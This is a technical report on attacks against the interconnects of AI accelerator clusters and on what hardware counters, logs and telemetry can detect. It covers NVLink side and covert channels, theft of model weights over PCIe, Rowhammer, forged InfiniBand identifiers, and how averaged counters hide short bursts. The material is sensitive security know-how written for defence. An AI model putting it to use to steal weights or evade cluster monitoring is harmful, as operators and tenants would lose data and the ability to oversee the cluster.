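# Detecting attacks on the interconnects of AI accelerator clusters

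## The links in an AI cluster and the ways they can be attacked

An AI accelerator is a processor for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google makes its own kind, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, which can work as one machine only because fast links let them read and write each other's memory. These links and the switches between them make up the cluster's interconnect. Model weights, intermediate results and processed training data cross it, so an attacker who can read, change or block that traffic may be able to steal a model, corrupt it or stop the work. Such attacks are hard to detect, largely because most of the traffic bypasses the servers' operating systems.

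The interconnect has several layers, with different owners and different weak points. When two racks exchange gradients, a routine step in training, the data crosses nearly every layer.

### From one accelerator's memory to another rack

During training, each accelerator (or group of accelerators) processes its own share of the data and computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the next correction to each model parameter. The accelerators must then sum their gradients and return the total to every copy of the model before the next step can start. This operation is called an all-reduce, one of several joint exchanges known as collective operations. Frequent all-reduces produce short bursts of traffic and congestion, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).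 Traffic in a training cluster is therefore uneven even without an attack or fault.

Suppose the accelerators sit in two of NVIDIA's current racks, the Vera Rubin NVL72, each holding 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. The gradient starts in a GPU's memory and leaves over NVLink, which is NVIDIA's scale-up fabric, a short-range network that joins accelerators in one server or rack. Early NVLink servers wired GPUs directly to one another. In the current racks, each GPU connects to switch chips (NVSwitches) and can reach the other 71 GPUs in its rack at the same speed.

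*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a program can move data over NVLink. It can request a copy from one GPU to another, let one GPU access the other's memory directly, or place the memory of several GPUs in one address space and let the system move the data. The host, meaning the server's main processor and operating system, does not have to copy the data, because a device can read or write memory itself. This is called direct memory access (DMA).

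NVIDIA rates NVLink 6, used by its Rubin GPUs, at 3 TB/s per GPU and 216 TB/s per rack. Older figures of 3.6 and 260 TB/s still appear elsewhere, including in NVIDIA's own engineering article on NVLink. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that the company lowered the figures on its product page in early September 2026 without an announcement. NVLink 5, used by the previous Blackwell GPUs, has 18 links per GPU and reaches 1.8 TB/s, according to a table in Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*. VentureBeat gives 130 TB/s for a full Blackwell rack. These figures combine both directions, so a GPU can send at about half the stated rate.

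How much of the gradient an attacker would find on a given link depends on how the software organises the sum. A common method has three stages. If two racks each hold N accelerators and the gradient has size G, each accelerator first collects one Nth of the gradient from all the others in its rack and adds it up, so each sends G(N − 1)/N within the rack. It then swaps its summed part, of size G/N, with its counterpart in the other rack and adds the two. Finally, it distributes the result within its own rack, sending G(N − 1)/N again. For a gradient of 10 GB and 72 GPUs per rack, each GPU sends about 9.9 GB over NVLink in each of the two in-rack stages, but only 0.14 GB to the other rack. A tap on a single network adapter would therefore capture one seventy-second of the rack's sum, while the scale-up fabric carries far more data, including gradients not yet summed across the rack.

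NVIDIA's switches can also do the additions themselves, which speeds up the exchange but places part of the computation in the network. In either arrangement, the total goes back to every accelerator, so one altered number can spread through the whole job in a single step.

To leave the rack, the gradient has to move from GPU memory to a network adapter, usually over PCIe, the general-purpose bus that connects processors, accelerators, adapters and storage inside a server. PCIe is much slower than NVLink. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists NVLink-C2C, NVIDIA's dedicated CPU-to-GPU link, at 1.8 TB/s, seven times the speed of PCIe Gen 6. That implies roughly 0.26 TB/s for PCIe.

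The adapter reads the gradient out of GPU memory and sends it to an adapter in the other rack, which writes it into GPU memory there. This is remote direct memory access (RDMA), or DMA between machines over a network. Oracle, which rents out such clusters, points out that RDMA makes the adapters a security concern, because they carry out the transfers and a customer with full control of a server can also control much of what its adapter does.

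The scale-out fabric is the network that joins servers and racks into one cluster. Its two dominant technologies are InfiniBand and RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE). InfiniBand comes from supercomputing and, according to Oracle, adds only about 500 nanoseconds of latency per switch. RoCE offers the same style of memory access on Ethernet equipment, which network operators have decades of practice securing. NVIDIA now lists 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth per GPU for the Rubin racks. In January 2026 it had given 1.6 terabits per second for the ConnectX-9 adapters serving each GPU, or 0.4 TB/s counting both directions.

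Other manufacturers arrange the scale-up layer differently. AMD's Infinity Fabric joins the accelerators within a server. AMD's Helios rack uses UALink, an open alternative to NVLink, carried over Ethernet. Google's Inter-Chip Interconnect (ICI) links each TPU to its neighbours in a grid, so data for a distant chip travels through other chips. Most published security research concerns NVIDIA hardware, and the results may not apply to these designs.

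| Link | What it joins | Bandwidth, both directions together |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink 5 (Blackwell) | GPUs in a rack | 1.8 TB/s per GPU |
| NVLink 6 (Rubin) | GPUs in a rack | 3 TB/s per GPU |
| UALink over Ethernet (AMD Helios) | Accelerators in a rack | 3.6 TB/s per accelerator |
| NVLink-C2C (Vera Rubin) | A CPU and its two GPUs | 1.8 TB/s per CPU |
| PCIe Gen 6 | Devices inside a server | About 0.26 TB/s |
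| InfiniBand or Ethernet (Rubin) | Servers and racks | 0.45 TB/s per GPU |

### The computers that run the links

Several small computers configure and supervise this hardware, and each is a possible source of evidence and a possible target. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a separate processor on the server board that lets administrators control the machine remotely. Guo and Tomlinson write that it runs independently of the host's operating system, connects to its own management network, and can change boot settings and install firmware. It also collects readings such as temperature and power draw. Their draft lists known BMC weaknesses, including insecure interfaces that give full remote access and ways for an attacker to move from the BMC to the host.

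A data processing unit (DPU) is a network adapter with its own processor and operating system. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 combines a 64-core CPU with a ConnectX-9 adapter. An operator can run security software on a DPU, and the host cannot switch that software off unless it can take over the DPU.

The fabric manager is the software that configures a fabric's switches and routes and collects their status. Its configuration determines which accelerators can reach each other. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of confidential computing on NVIDIA's Blackwell servers, describes a machine with eight GPUs behind two NVSwitches, where management software divides the fabric into partitions before the customer's system boots. Because the customer doesn't control that software, the customer has to rely on the operator to isolate its GPUs.

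InfiniBand has an equivalent, the subnet manager, but it sits on the same fabric that it manages. Oracle's engineers explain that InfiniBand's designers had in mind supercomputers with a single trusted owner. In normal operation, the subnet manager has to exchange messages with every adapter, including those in servers where an untrusted user has administrator rights.

### What an attack can do

An attacker may only want to observe, and the most complete way to do so is to read the data itself. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites two attacks that did this. In Hermes, an observer on the PCIe bus reconstructed a neural network without loss from captured packets alone. TunnelS used modified drivers to copy out GPU memory during idle moments on PCIe while the victim's model kept running. Both attacks succeed partly because common AI software stores weights in large contiguous blocks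 and reads them in a fixed order, so the raw bytes reveal the model's structure.

An attacker may also observe only the activity on a link, not the data it carries. A side channel is a measurable effect, such as delay, from which an observer infers what someone else's program is doing. Zhang and colleagues used NVLink activity to recognise which of 18 applications another user was running, with an F1 score of up to 97.78%. F1 combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of actual cases that were found. On Google's cloud, they also identified which cartoon character a victim in a separate virtual machine was rendering, with a score above 88%. No model weights leaked in these tests, but knowing which model a competitor runs, and when, has some value by itself.

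Two cooperating programs can use the same kind of effect as a covert channel to pass data where the operator allows no communication. One program loads the link in a pattern and the other measures the delays. Zhang and colleagues reached 70.59 kilobits per second between two GPUs, with 4.78% errors. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a timing channel between tenants on separate GPUs that runs through the host memory they share instead of the GPU link.

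Altering data or memory is potentially the most damaging class of attack, but there is less evidence for it on these links. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing, includes in its threat model an adversary who manipulates traffic between CPU and GPU. That means the design should withstand such an attack, not that anyone has changed a gradient in transit. The evidence for changes in memory is stronger. In a Rowhammer attack, rapidly and repeatedly accessing some memory cells flips bits in neighbouring ones, and researchers have done this over a network and, separately, on GPU memory. Guo and Tomlinson cite work in which such flips substantially reduced a model's accuracy.

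The remaining attacks target the fabric itself, by misrouting or disrupting traffic. Oracle describes what a customer with administrator rights could try on InfiniBand. Each adapter has a 64-bit identifier, which the subnet manager uses to assign it to a customer's partition. The customer can change that identifier to impersonate another customer. Without further safeguards, the best outcome is that the subnet manager detects the duplicate and disables both adapters, which also cuts off the customer being impersonated. An attacker could also send management messages to reprogram parts of the fabric, or flood the subnet manager with requests.

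Oracle says that it blocks all of these, and its defences also raise alarms. For example, switches report packets that carry the wrong partition key, and the subnet manager reports attempts to use it without the right credentials. These alarms cover violations of configured rules, so an attacker who stays within the rules and measures delays does not trigger them. Oracle does not publish how often its alarms fire or how many of them indicate real attacks.

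### Where the attacker stands

An attacker's options depend mostly on what access they already have. A tenant is a customer or team that shares a cluster with others it does not trust. Some clouds give a tenant a virtual machine, while others give it a whole server with administrator rights. The difference matters because Oracle's InfiniBand scenarios assume a whole server. An attacker who compromises a host controls the victim's server or one near it, including its drivers and access to PCIe. Compromising firmware or management software gives deeper access. For example, an attacker who controls the fabric manager could change the partitions that are supposed to keep tenants apart.

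People with physical access include technicians, intruders and anyone who handles the equipment on its way to the data centre. Jain and colleagues consider an attacker who inserts a snooping device into the PCIe connection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* excludes more invasive attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its internal wiring, because they are difficult and very likely to destroy the chip.

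Jain and colleagues also count another tenant's GPU on the same NVLink fabric as an attacker with "potential visibility" into its neighbours' memory. But if the fabric manager has set the partitions correctly, that GPU should have no route to the memory, so the attack would require a configuration mistake, a flaw in the switch or a compromised manager. The timing and activity leaks require no such fault, since Zhang and colleagues obtained theirs from equipment that was working as its makers intended.

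In the table below, "shown" means researchers have demonstrated the effect. "Possible" means an attacker in that position has the necessary access, but the evidence is a threat model or an inference from how the hardware works.

| Attacker's position | Observe | Pass data covertly | Alter data or memory | Misroute or disrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Shown: activity on NVLink | Shown: NVLink and host memory | Shown for memory bits (Rowhammer) | Possible: forged identifiers, flooding |
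| Compromised host | Shown: GPU memory copied over PCIe | Possible | Possible: CPU-to-GPU traffic | Possible: denial of service at will |
| Compromised firmware or management software | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible: routes and partitions |
| Physical access | Shown: model rebuilt from PCIe packets | Possible with an implanted device | Possible on PCIe | Possible: a pulled cable is enough |

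Encrypting the links would change some of these entries, mainly those about reading and altering data in transit. It would help much less against timing attacks or disruption. In practice, an attacker can also combine positions. For example, an attacker who starts as a tenant with a whole server might exploit its BMC, plant firmware that survives until the next customer arrives, and then operate from a compromised host.

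### What counts as detection

For a defender, detection means a correct and timely alarm that points to the source of the attack. A record of the attack in a system's logs is not necessarily enough. The standard measures are therefore the share of attacks that cause an alarm, the number of false alarms, the delay before an alarm, and whether the alarm identifies the tenant, device or link responsible.

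False alarms are a serious problem at this scale. A Blackwell rack has 72 GPUs with 18 NVLink links each, or 1,296 links. If a monitor checked every link once a minute and gave a false alarm once in a million checks, it would raise almost two false alarms per rack per day, or about 187 a day in a cluster of 100 racks. If one real attack happened in a year and the monitor caught it, that alarm would be one among roughly 68,000. This error rate is hypothetical, but few real monitors would do better, and links in large clusters also fail often for ordinary reasons.

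How long a defender has to detect a theft depends on how much data the attacker needs and how fast the channel can carry it. Copying a model with 1 TB of weights through a covert channel at 70.59 kilobits per second would take about three and a half years, so a detector that needs a week is quick enough. A 256-bit encryption key passes through the same channel in under four milliseconds. An attacker who can use a Rubin GPU's full network bandwidth, about 0.22 TB/s in one direction, could in principle send the entire model in less than five seconds. No person could respond in that time, so the defence has to be a limit set in advance.

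Attribution is often the weakest part, because several programs may share a link and the link's total traffic does not show how much came from each. If an attacker taps PCIe and only listens, there may be no anomaly in the traffic to attribute, and the evidence would have to come from inspecting the server.

### Laboratory results and real-world use

Everything marked "shown" in the table comes from researchers attacking equipment they owned or rented. Zhang and colleagues used P100 and V100 GPUs, which date from 2016 and 2017 and use the first two generations of NVLink. They left NVSwitch for later work. A Rubin GPU has ten times the NVLink bandwidth of a V100, and its traffic passes through switches that the older servers did not have, so the 70 kilobits per second and the recognition scores might be higher or lower on a current rack. The test on Google's cloud is the closest to real conditions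 because it crossed the boundary between virtual machines on a commercial service, but it also used the older hardware and depended on the attacker being able to install an outdated driver.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public case of an attacker using an accelerator interconnect against a real victim. Guo and Tomlinson name real incidents, but these came through software and public interfaces: a malicious package that reached users of the PyTorch machine-learning library in December 2022, a criminal group that poisoned code on Hugging Face and GitHub in 2024, and large-scale querying of commercial models to copy them. The NIST draft says only that side channels and leaks between tenants may occur. Oracle's article describes attacks that its engineers anticipated and gives no example of one that happened.

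The most likely explanation for the lack of reported cases is that attackers have had easier options. Stealing a password or poisoning a software package takes less skill than timing an NVLink transfer, and can yield more. But the lack of reports is weak evidence that the attacks are not happening, because victims can only report attacks they notice. Guo and Tomlinson say that the hardware, firmware and drivers around accelerators often lack sufficient monitoring.

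## What the hardware records and what it leaves out

Accelerators, switches and network adapters record a lot about their links, but nearly all of this instrumentation is meant for finding faults and tuning performance. Most of it consists of counters, which are hardware registers that tally events such as bytes sent or errors detected without storing the transmitted data. Devices also log failures, and on some networks an operator can copy the packets themselves. These records are best on Ethernet and worst on the scale-up fabric, which carries most of the traffic.

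### PCIe errors

PCIe devices report errors through a standard mechanism called Advanced Error Reporting. When a device receives a damaged or unexpected packet, it sends an error message to the root port, where the PCIe bus meets the CPU, and Linux writes the details to the system log. An example log entry in the Linux kernel documentation includes the ID of the reporting device, the type of error (a request that the device did not support) and the header of the packet that caused it. The header of a memory request contains the memory address and the ID of the device that sent the request. The error log is therefore one of the few records from any of these links that let an operator examine a single transaction. But a device that reads memory it has permission to read causes no error, and neither does a passive tap unless it weakens the signal.

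The log also omits entries when errors come quickly. By default, Linux prints at most 10 messages per device and error type every 5 seconds, according to Linux kernel documentation. Fatal errors are never limited, and administrators can change the setting. If a device caused 1,000 non-fatal errors a second, the log would hold 10 out of every 5,000. Linux keeps separate error counters, but a faulty device may show zero errors while the count rises at the other end of its link, according to the kernel documentation's *PCIe Device AER statistics*.

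### What a GPU counts on its links

NVIDIA's GPUs count the bytes they send and receive over PCIe and NVLink, and operators usually read these counts with NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). According to *Profiling*, part of the DCGM manual, DCGM takes a reading every second by default and every 100 milliseconds at the fastest. Each reading is an average, so a GPU that moves 1 GB in a second shows 1 GB/s whether the data moved steadily or in a single burst. In production, readings can be much further apart. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 100-millisecond minimum for another NVIDIA interface, but its four weeks of data from a working system had only one sample a minute.

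Reading the counters takes administrator rights on current drivers, and the readings have gaps that matter for security. Some GPUs cannot read all their counters at once, so DCGM alternates between groups, and if an operator asks for readings too often, some come back as zero, just as they would for an idle link. NVIDIA's developer tools need the same counters, so an administrator can pause DCGM's collection, which blanks the readings for every GPU that the monitoring service covers. An attacker with administrator rights could do the same, but software can tell a blank from a zero, so a monitor could raise an alarm when a blank appears.

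The NVLink count excludes packet headers according to NVIDIA's profiling page but includes them according to NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, the full list of DCGM's measurements. On the two early NVLink generations that Zhang and colleagues studied, a packet carried 32 to 256 bytes of data in 16-byte units. If the header takes up one unit, including it adds about 6% to the count for the largest packets and 50% for the smallest. An operator who wants to compare the count with what a training job should have sent needs to know which page is right.

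Zhang and colleagues also tested what the counters record when two programs share a link. They found 14 NVLink counters, some with "user" in the name and others with "total", but no documentation of the difference. One program sent data continuously from one GPU to another and read the counters while the rendering program Blender drew five frames using the same link. The user counters did not register Blender's traffic, but the total counters showed all five of its transfers. A total counter therefore combines the traffic of every program on the link, and anyone who can read it learns something about other users' activity.

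DCGM also reports errors on NVLink. The receiver recalculates each packet's checksum, and if it doesn't match, the sender resends the packet, which counts as a replay. If the link itself fails, the devices at both ends try to re-establish it, which counts as a recovery. From NVLink 5 onwards, DCGM also counts malformed packets, packets lost to full buffers and errors that the hardware corrected, but only as totals across all of a GPU's links.

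Checksums of this kind protect against noise, but an attacker who alters a packet inside a switch can compute a new checksum to match, so the error count stays at zero. Operators disagree about what the counts mean even for ordinary faults. The health check in Facebook Research's *nvlink* allows no replays by default, while NVIDIA stopped treating them as a failure in version 3.3.1 of DCGM, according to its *DCGM Release Notes*.

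### NVLink switches and racks

NVSwitches have their own counters for bytes and errors on each port. DCGM also lists latency counters, which sort a port's traffic into four classes (low, medium, high and "panic"), and a counter for how long an NVLink port waited to send. The latency and wait counters are probably the most useful for detecting when one program is delaying another's traffic, which a byte count does not show. They do not identify the program that caused the delay, and NVIDIA warns that some GPUs and drivers do not support every measurement in its list.

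When a switch malfunctions, its driver writes a numbered error, or SXid, to the system log. Red Hat's *Message log error* gives an example that contains the switch's PCIe address, the error number 20034, the word "Fatal", the number of the faulty link (30) and eight unexplained hexadecimal values. The entry has no field for a program or tenant. The switches' operating system also logs events such as the disabling of a port, which could be a sign of sabotage. In the version that NVIDIA's *Event Management* covers, administrators could read these events only from the command line.

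NVIDIA's NMX Telemetry software collects counters from the GPUs, network adapters and switches across a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Telemetry Collection Configuration* gives a default of one sample a minute, but an operator can shorten the interval or turn collection off. The software has a web endpoint that supplies only the latest sample, according to NVIDIA's *Prometheus Metrics Endpoint*, so an operator who relies on it has to store each sample for later investigation. NVIDIA's *NMX Telemetry (NMX-T) Documentation v0.9.02-PS Level* also describes a central service for the system logs of the whole NVLink domain.

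NVIDIA's *NVLink Info* lists counters for the gradient sums that switches compute. The counters cover the packets and data that arrive, the responses the switch generates and the packets it drops. An operator might notice from these counts that a contribution went missing, but the counts would stay the same if someone changed one number in the sum.

NVIDIA also has a tool called nvswitch-audit, which checks the routes between GPUs but not the traffic on them. NVIDIA recommends running it periodically as virtual machines start and stop. It could expose an attack that had opened a forbidden route. By default, however, a GB200 NVL72 rack is a single partition in which all 72 GPUs can communicate, according to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*. The audit can therefore find a forbidden route only if the operator has divided the rack into smaller partitions.

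### InfiniBand and Ethernet

Every InfiniBand port counts the bytes and packets it handles, the errors it receives, the packets it discards and the time it spends waiting to send. The fabric's management software can read these counters on all ports, so the operator can monitor them without relying on a customer's server. However, the counters give only totals for all the traffic that crosses a port.

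Ethernet needs extra counters because RDMA works badly when packets go missing. With RoCE, a switch whose buffers are filling up can send its neighbour a pause signal, or mark passing packets so that the sender slows down. Switches and adapters count the pauses, the marks and any packets they still have to drop. A tenant who floods the network can push up all these counts, but so can an ordinary all-reduce. Pauses also spread backwards from switch to switch, so the pause count may rise several links away from the cause.

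Some Ethernet switches can take readings up to a thousand times as often as DCGM can. NVIDIA's *High Frequency Telemetry* describes a function for Spectrum-4 and later switches that reads bytes, packets and buffer levels as often as every 100 microseconds. It suits short investigations better than permanent monitoring. Someone has to restart the stream after an hour at most, and the function does not work on ports that use eight lanes. One counter on one port also produces about 90 MB in ten seconds, which would be almost 800 GB over a full day. The switches can also build histograms of buffer use and latency, described in NVIDIA's *ASIC Monitoring*, but a histogram does not record exactly when each burst happened.

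Ethernet operators can also look at individual packets. With packet sampling, a switch copies the header, including the sender's and receiver's addresses, from one in every few thousand packets. With in-band telemetry, each switch along the route adds its identity, the time and the length of its queue to a packet. An operator can temporarily mirror all of a port's traffic to a separate machine. The headers identify the connection, which the operator can often trace to a tenant. Nothing comparable appears in NVIDIA's documentation for NVLink.

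### Optical modules, retimers and collective libraries

The modules at the ends of an optical cable measure their own temperature and voltage and the strength of the light they send and receive. The light readings could reveal a physical tap, because a splitter that diverts 10% of the light lowers the received power by about 0.46 decibels, and one that diverts half lowers it by about 3 decibels. Absolute readings are often too inaccurate to show such a drop, so a defender would have to compare each module's readings with its earlier ones. Dirt and ageing also weaken the signal, and a technician who installs a tap during planned maintenance can blame the maintenance for any sudden drop.

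Retimers are chips that clean up and resend electrical signals so they can travel farther, and they can also report on signal quality. Marvell's *Keeping AI Clusters Fast & Reliable with Real‑Time Interconnect Telemetry* describes a system that combines readings from PCIe retimers with those from optical and electrical modules. Marvell presents it as a reliability tool. Using it to detect taps would require testing how much each kind of tap changes the readings, and no such test appears to be public for AI clusters.

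Collective libraries such as NVIDIA's NCCL, which organise all-reduces, can log each operation with the amount and type of data. This detailed logging is normally off. When it is on, an operator can estimate how many bytes the job should have sent and compare the result with the hardware counters. But the log comes from the job's own process, so a compromised job can falsify it. The log also omits copies that bypass the library.

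Zhang and colleagues note that AMD offers interfaces comparable to NVIDIA's for measuring memory and communication. AMD's management tools also report how much data moves over the links between GPUs. Google has published less about its TPU interconnect. Its cloud customers get figures for the chips they rent, but presumably only Google's engineers can see detailed records of the links.

| Source | What it records | Interval | Who can read it | Does it identify the program or tenant? |
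|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe error reports | Error type, device, header of the faulty packet | At each error; by default 10 log messages per 5 seconds for each device and non-fatal error type | Host administrator | Device only |
| GPU byte counters | PCIe and NVLink traffic | 1 second by default, 100 milliseconds at the fastest | Host administrator | GPU; tenant if the GPU has only one |
| NVLink error counters | Checksum errors, replays, recoveries | Whenever software reads them | Software on the host | GPU or link |
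| NVSwitch counters and logs | Bytes, errors, latency classes, faults | Whenever software reads them; logs at each fault | Whoever manages the switch | Port or link |
| NMX Telemetry | Counters from GPUs, adapters and switches | 60 seconds by default | Rack operator | Device and port |
| InfiniBand port counters | Bytes, errors, discards, waiting time | Whenever software reads them | Fabric operator | Port |
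| Ethernet counters | Bytes, pauses, congestion marks, drops | Usually seconds; down to 100 microseconds for bytes on some switches | Network operator | Port |
| Packet sampling, in-band telemetry | Headers, route, queue length | A fraction of packets | Network operator | Connection, and often the tenant |
| Optical modules and retimers | Light or signal quality, temperature | Whenever software reads them | Server or network operator | Link |
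| NCCL logs | Collective operations and their size | Each operation, if switched on | User who runs the job | Program, but it can falsify the log |

An operator cannot always read the sources in this table. On servers that assign whole GPUs to virtual machines, NVIDIA's driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine, so the GPU's error messages go to the customer's log. For this case, NVIDIA instructs operators to test the GPUs after the customer has left. It also lists a way to read GPU errors through the server's management hardware, bypassing the driver.

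### Recording everything on NVLink

None of the counters store the data itself, so an investigator would want a full recording of the traffic to find out whether someone copied a model's weights or changed a gradient.

Recording traffic in both directions at every GPU in a fully loaded Blackwell rack would produce 130 TB of data each second, or about 11 million TB a day. At 10 GB/s per solid-state drive, storing it would take 13,000 drives writing in parallel, plus a second network as fast as NVLink to carry the data to them. Most of this traffic would be recorded twice, because a byte that leaves one GPU usually arrives at another. Recording each transfer once would halve the rate to 65 TB/s, which is still far too much. A Rubin rack would produce about two-thirds more data than a Blackwell rack at NVIDIA's lowered rating of 216 TB/s, and twice as much at the earlier rating of 260 TB/s,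 which still appears in NVIDIA's engineering article on NVLink.

Keeping only the packet headers would reduce the amount of data, but not enough. If NVLink 5 packets resemble those that Zhang and colleagues studied, with up to 256 bytes of data and a 16-byte header, the headers would come to at least 4 TB/s. Permanently recording either full packets or headers is unrealistic at this speed. A short recording of a single link is more plausible. Each of a Blackwell GPU's 18 links carries up to 100 GB/s across both directions, so a ten-second recording would take up to 1 TB.

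### How averages hide short bursts

Counters take far less storage because they reduce millions of packets to one number, but this also removes the timing. If an attacker sends data over an idle link at full rate for one millisecond, the link's average load rises by 0.1% of its capacity when measured over one second, by 1% over 100 milliseconds, and by less than 0.002% over one minute, the default interval of NMX Telemetry. An Ethernet switch that takes a reading every 100 microseconds would show about ten consecutive readings at full load.

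A Blackwell GPU can send about 0.9 GB over NVLink in one millisecond. A byte counter includes a burst of that size in its total, but ordinary variation can easily hide it. For the 10 GB gradient in the earlier example, each GPU sends about 20 GB over NVLink in a single all-reduce, so one more or one fewer all-reduce in the sampling interval changes the total by over twenty times the size of the burst.

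Covert channels that work through delay are even harder to see in an average. Zhang and colleagues achieved 70.59 kilobits per second, or about 7,000 bits during DCGM's shortest interval. An operator sees only the average load from sending those bits, not the pattern that carries the message. A lasting rise in that load might still be noticeable, especially if the two programs have no legitimate reason to use the link.

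### Whose traffic it was

Traffic is easiest to attribute when each GPU has a single tenant. Run:ai, NVIDIA's software for allocating GPUs, adds up PCIe and NVLink transfer rates for each workload as well as each GPU, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*. These figures can show that a particular customer's job sent an unusually large amount of data. If several programs share a GPU, the ordinary byte counters cannot separate their traffic. NVIDIA can divide some GPUs into hardware partitions and report metrics for each partition, but not for individual programs within a partition.

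Even with one tenant per GPU, byte counters do not record where the data went. A 72-GPU rack has 5,112 possible sender-receiver pairs, but the counters provide only 144 totals, one for data sent and one for data received on each GPU. Many different traffic patterns would produce the same totals, including some in which one customer's data went to another.

In principle, an operator could still use the totals to look for a leak between tenants. If a tenant's GPUs communicate only with each other, the bytes they send should roughly match the bytes they receive, and a growing surplus of sent data would mean that some of it had gone elsewhere. Readings taken 10 milliseconds apart could differ by 9 GB on a busy Blackwell GPU, but this error would not build up over time, so a continuing leak would eventually exceed it. Switches that copy packets to several GPUs or add up gradients would also make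 the two totals differ, and the operator would have to correct for this. There appears to be no published test of this method on NVLink.

### The lack of an independent tap

Nearly all of the evidence about NVLink comes from NVIDIA's chips, firmware and software. If an attacker takes over the firmware that reports a counter, the operator needs a second measurement to detect false values. On Ethernet, an optical splitter or a different manufacturer's switch can provide one. For PCIe, laboratories use analysers that plug in between a device and its slot, but these are too expensive and awkward to install across a cluster.

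There appears to be no commercial tap for NVLink that an operator could install in a working rack. NVIDIA does not publish the full protocol, and its documentation describes no mirror port on the switches. According to NVIDIA, the NVLink spine in a Vera Rubin rack has 5,000 cables. A device on one of them would capture only a fraction of one GPU's traffic, and splitting such a fast electrical signal can make it too weak for the receiver. These difficulties also make it harder for a thief with physical access to tap the links.

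### Physical limits and vendors' choices

Storing all NVLink traffic is impractical because of the amount of data, and no change in documentation or software will fix that. Most of the other gaps come from manufacturers' decisions.

Reading the counters more often would use little bandwidth. If software read an eight-byte counter for each direction of a Blackwell rack's 1,296 NVLink links every 100 microseconds, the readings would total about 0.2 GB/s across the rack, a tiny fraction of the traffic on those links. It is unclear whether existing GPUs could supply readings that quickly, since NVIDIA has not explained the 100-millisecond limit. But its Ethernet switches already read their counters every 100 microseconds, so a future NVLink switch could probably do so too.

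Packet sampling would also be feasible on a new switch. Copying one header in a million would produce about 4 MB/s in a fully loaded Blackwell rack, assuming the packet size that Zhang and colleagues found on older hardware. A thief who copied 1 TB of model weights would send about 4 billion packets, and the sample would include roughly 4,000 of their headers. If the headers identify both GPUs, that would be ample evidence of a transfer between two tenants. But sampling would almost certainly miss the theft of a 256-bit encryption key, which fits in a single packet.

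Manufacturers could also publish the meaning of their error codes, label traffic by tenant and provide a mirror port for short recordings. These features require chip space and engineering time, and operators have mostly asked for speed and reliability. More detailed measurements could also help attackers. NVIDIA's driver can now restrict the counters to administrators, but Zhang and colleagues bypassed this restriction in their Google cloud test by installing an older driver. If NVIDIA made its counters a thousand times faster without blocking this workaround, an attacker would also get the additional detail.

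## Attacks that use only normal traffic and timing

A link can carry only a limited amount of data at once, so when two programs share it, some of their packets have to wait. One program can therefore detect when the other is busy by repeatedly timing small transfers of its own. The hardware raises no error, because both programs use only memory they are allowed to use and every packet arrives intact, if slightly late. The spying program can time its transfers with an ordinary processor instruction that any program may call.

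In *Beyond the Bridge*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024) measured this delay between two V100 GPUs. Copying 256 bytes took 28,356 clock cycles on an idle link and 68,368 while another program was copying 1.25 MB. Two cooperating programs without special privileges used the difference to pass data at 45.5 kilobits per second with a 3.22% error rate.

The group's fuller study, *NVBleed*, covers a DGX-1 server with P100 GPUs and a Google cloud server with V100s. Zhang and colleagues found that even a 4-byte transfer by one program could lengthen another's 256-byte copy by more than 10%. Above 256 bytes, the delay was consistent on both machines. It was larger on the DGX-1, where the two GPUs had one NVLink connection between them, than on Google's server, where they had three.

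The wire probably accounts for little of this delay. A full NVLink packet occupies one V100 link for about 11 nanoseconds, while each timed copy took around 14 microseconds, judging by the speed of the covert channel. A 10% delay is about a hundred times longer than the wait for one packet to pass. Zhang and colleagues attribute the contention to circuits inside the GPU (the crossbar and the hub that feeds the link) and to the link's ports. Some of it could also arise in the driver, which both programs share. If the delay arises mostly outside the wire, a faster link would not necessarily remove it, and a monitor on the wire would not observe its source.

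### What a spy could learn over NVLink

The covert channel in *NVBleed* was fastest on the V100s, at 70.59 kilobits per second with 4.78% errors. On the older P100 server, it ran at 60.71 kilobits per second with 1.86% errors. If every error were a flipped bit, the theoretical limit after error correction would be about 51 kilobits per second on the V100s and 53 on the P100s, so the P100 channel is at least as good. A version that read NVLink's traffic counters instead of a clock reached only 1.88 kilobits per second, because reading the counters takes so long.

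For the side channel, Zhang and colleagues recorded eight molecular simulations and the training of ten neural networks, 50 times each. They trained a classifier on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. With both timing and counters, the best F1 score was 97.78%, which corresponds to about four mistakes in 180 test recordings. With timing alone, it was 96.77%.

Those scores are for programs that ran on two GPUs. When the same programs ran on eight V100s, the best score fell to 73.41% with timing alone and 85.40% with counters as well. The spy monitored only one of the victim's links, and a job spread over more GPUs is harder to recognise from a single link. The classifier also chose among only 18 programs, all of which it was trained on. A spy in a real cluster would encounter unfamiliar programs and jobs that use thousands of GPUs, so the published scores are probably close to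 a best case for the attacker.

The rendering tests were harder. The spy had to identify which of 50 cartoon characters was being rendered, and the scene, camera angle and resolution were always the same. A random guess would be right 2% of the time. With both programs in one virtual machine, the spy's F1 score was 86.86% from timing alone and 91.56% with counters added.

### The test across virtual machines

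When the spy and the victim ran in separate virtual machines, the score was still 88.57%. But Zhang and colleagues had rented a single cloud instance with four V100s and created both virtual machines inside it, with two GPUs each. They did not show that Google would place two customers on GPUs that share NVLink connections. An attacker would also have to get onto the same physical machine as the victim, which the researchers assume is possible based on earlier research.

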